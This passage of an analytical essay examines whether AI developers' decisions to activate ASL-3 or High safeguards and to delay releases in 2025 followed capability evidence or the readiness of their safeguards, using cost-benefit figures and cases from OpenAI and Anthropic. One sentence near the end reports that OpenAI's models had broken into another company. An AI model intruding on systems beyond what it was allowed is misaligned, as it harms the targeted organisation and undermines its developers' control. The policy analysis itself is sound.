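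If the safeguards didn't exist and the company's only option were to delay the release by six months, the delay would cost $1.5 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users. It would prevent $1.25 billion of harm from misuse if the model is over the threshold. At a probability of 5%, the expected benefit is only $62.5 million, so under the rule the company would release the model.

But if the harm were a hundred times larger, as it might be if misuse could start a pandemic, the expected benefit of the delay would be $6.25 billion and the company should wait. Ready-made safeguards are worth using under either estimate of the harm, but whether to delay depends on which estimate is right. Nobody can estimate the chance and damage of an AI-assisted pandemic precisely enough to settle that, so the rule is much less useful when delay is the only option.

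Competition also makes delay harder to justify. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one, so the delay prevents less harm but has the same drawbacks. Anthropic said it changed its policy in 2026 because of a "collective action problem", meaning that the overall risk depends on what many developers do.

A firm commitment to pause can stop a company from making this calculation under pressure, when it has a strong incentive to underestimate the harm. OpenAI had made such a commitment for Critical capability in biology, but none of the five releases tested it.

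### Did activation follow the evidence or the safeguards?

A less flattering possibility is that the companies stopped ruling out the danger once they had safeguards ready, and that the evidence about the models had less influence on the dates.

OpenAI's record fits this explanation best. On 16 April, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3, a model it placed below High. It treated the closely related ChatGPT agent as High 92 days later. Between the two releases, the safeguards changed more clearly than the test results did.

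Under OpenAI's earlier framework, a High rating could also block a release. The rules that OpenAI applied in February allowed it to release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. By July, OpenAI could give ChatGPT agent a High rating and still launch it.

Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 3.7 raises a similar suspicion. Anthropic released the model under ASL-2 despite its high virology score, when it had made only "significant progress" towards readying the ASL-3 safeguards.

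The companies can reasonably reply that the purpose of a margin is to allow early preparation. If a warning works, the safeguards are ready before anyone has proof of danger, and the company can switch them on as soon as there is serious doubt about safety. Once the safeguards are finished, using them takes less additional work, so the decision rule recommends activation at a lower probability of danger than before. A company acting in good faith would therefore often activate its safeguards soon after completing them.

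Because both explanations predict about the same timing, cases where they would lead to different decisions are better evidence, and Claude Sonnet 4 is one. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready when it launched the model but kept it under ASL-2 because its results were less worrying than those of Opus 4. So having the safeguards ready wasn't enough for Anthropic to use them on every new model.

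None of the 2025 releases was the opposite case, a model with strong evidence of danger and no safeguards, which a company would have to hold back. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in August 2026 when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, which suggests that it will accept some delay if the evidence is strong enough. But this was a few weeks after its models had broken into another company, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done in early 2025.

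The reply justifies using safeguards early on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 3.7 and o3 were safe without them. If o3 had crossed the threshold, the public would have had access to it for 92 days with only partial protection. A company could address this suspicion by stating, when it first gives a warning, which result will lead it to activate the safeguards or hold the model back.
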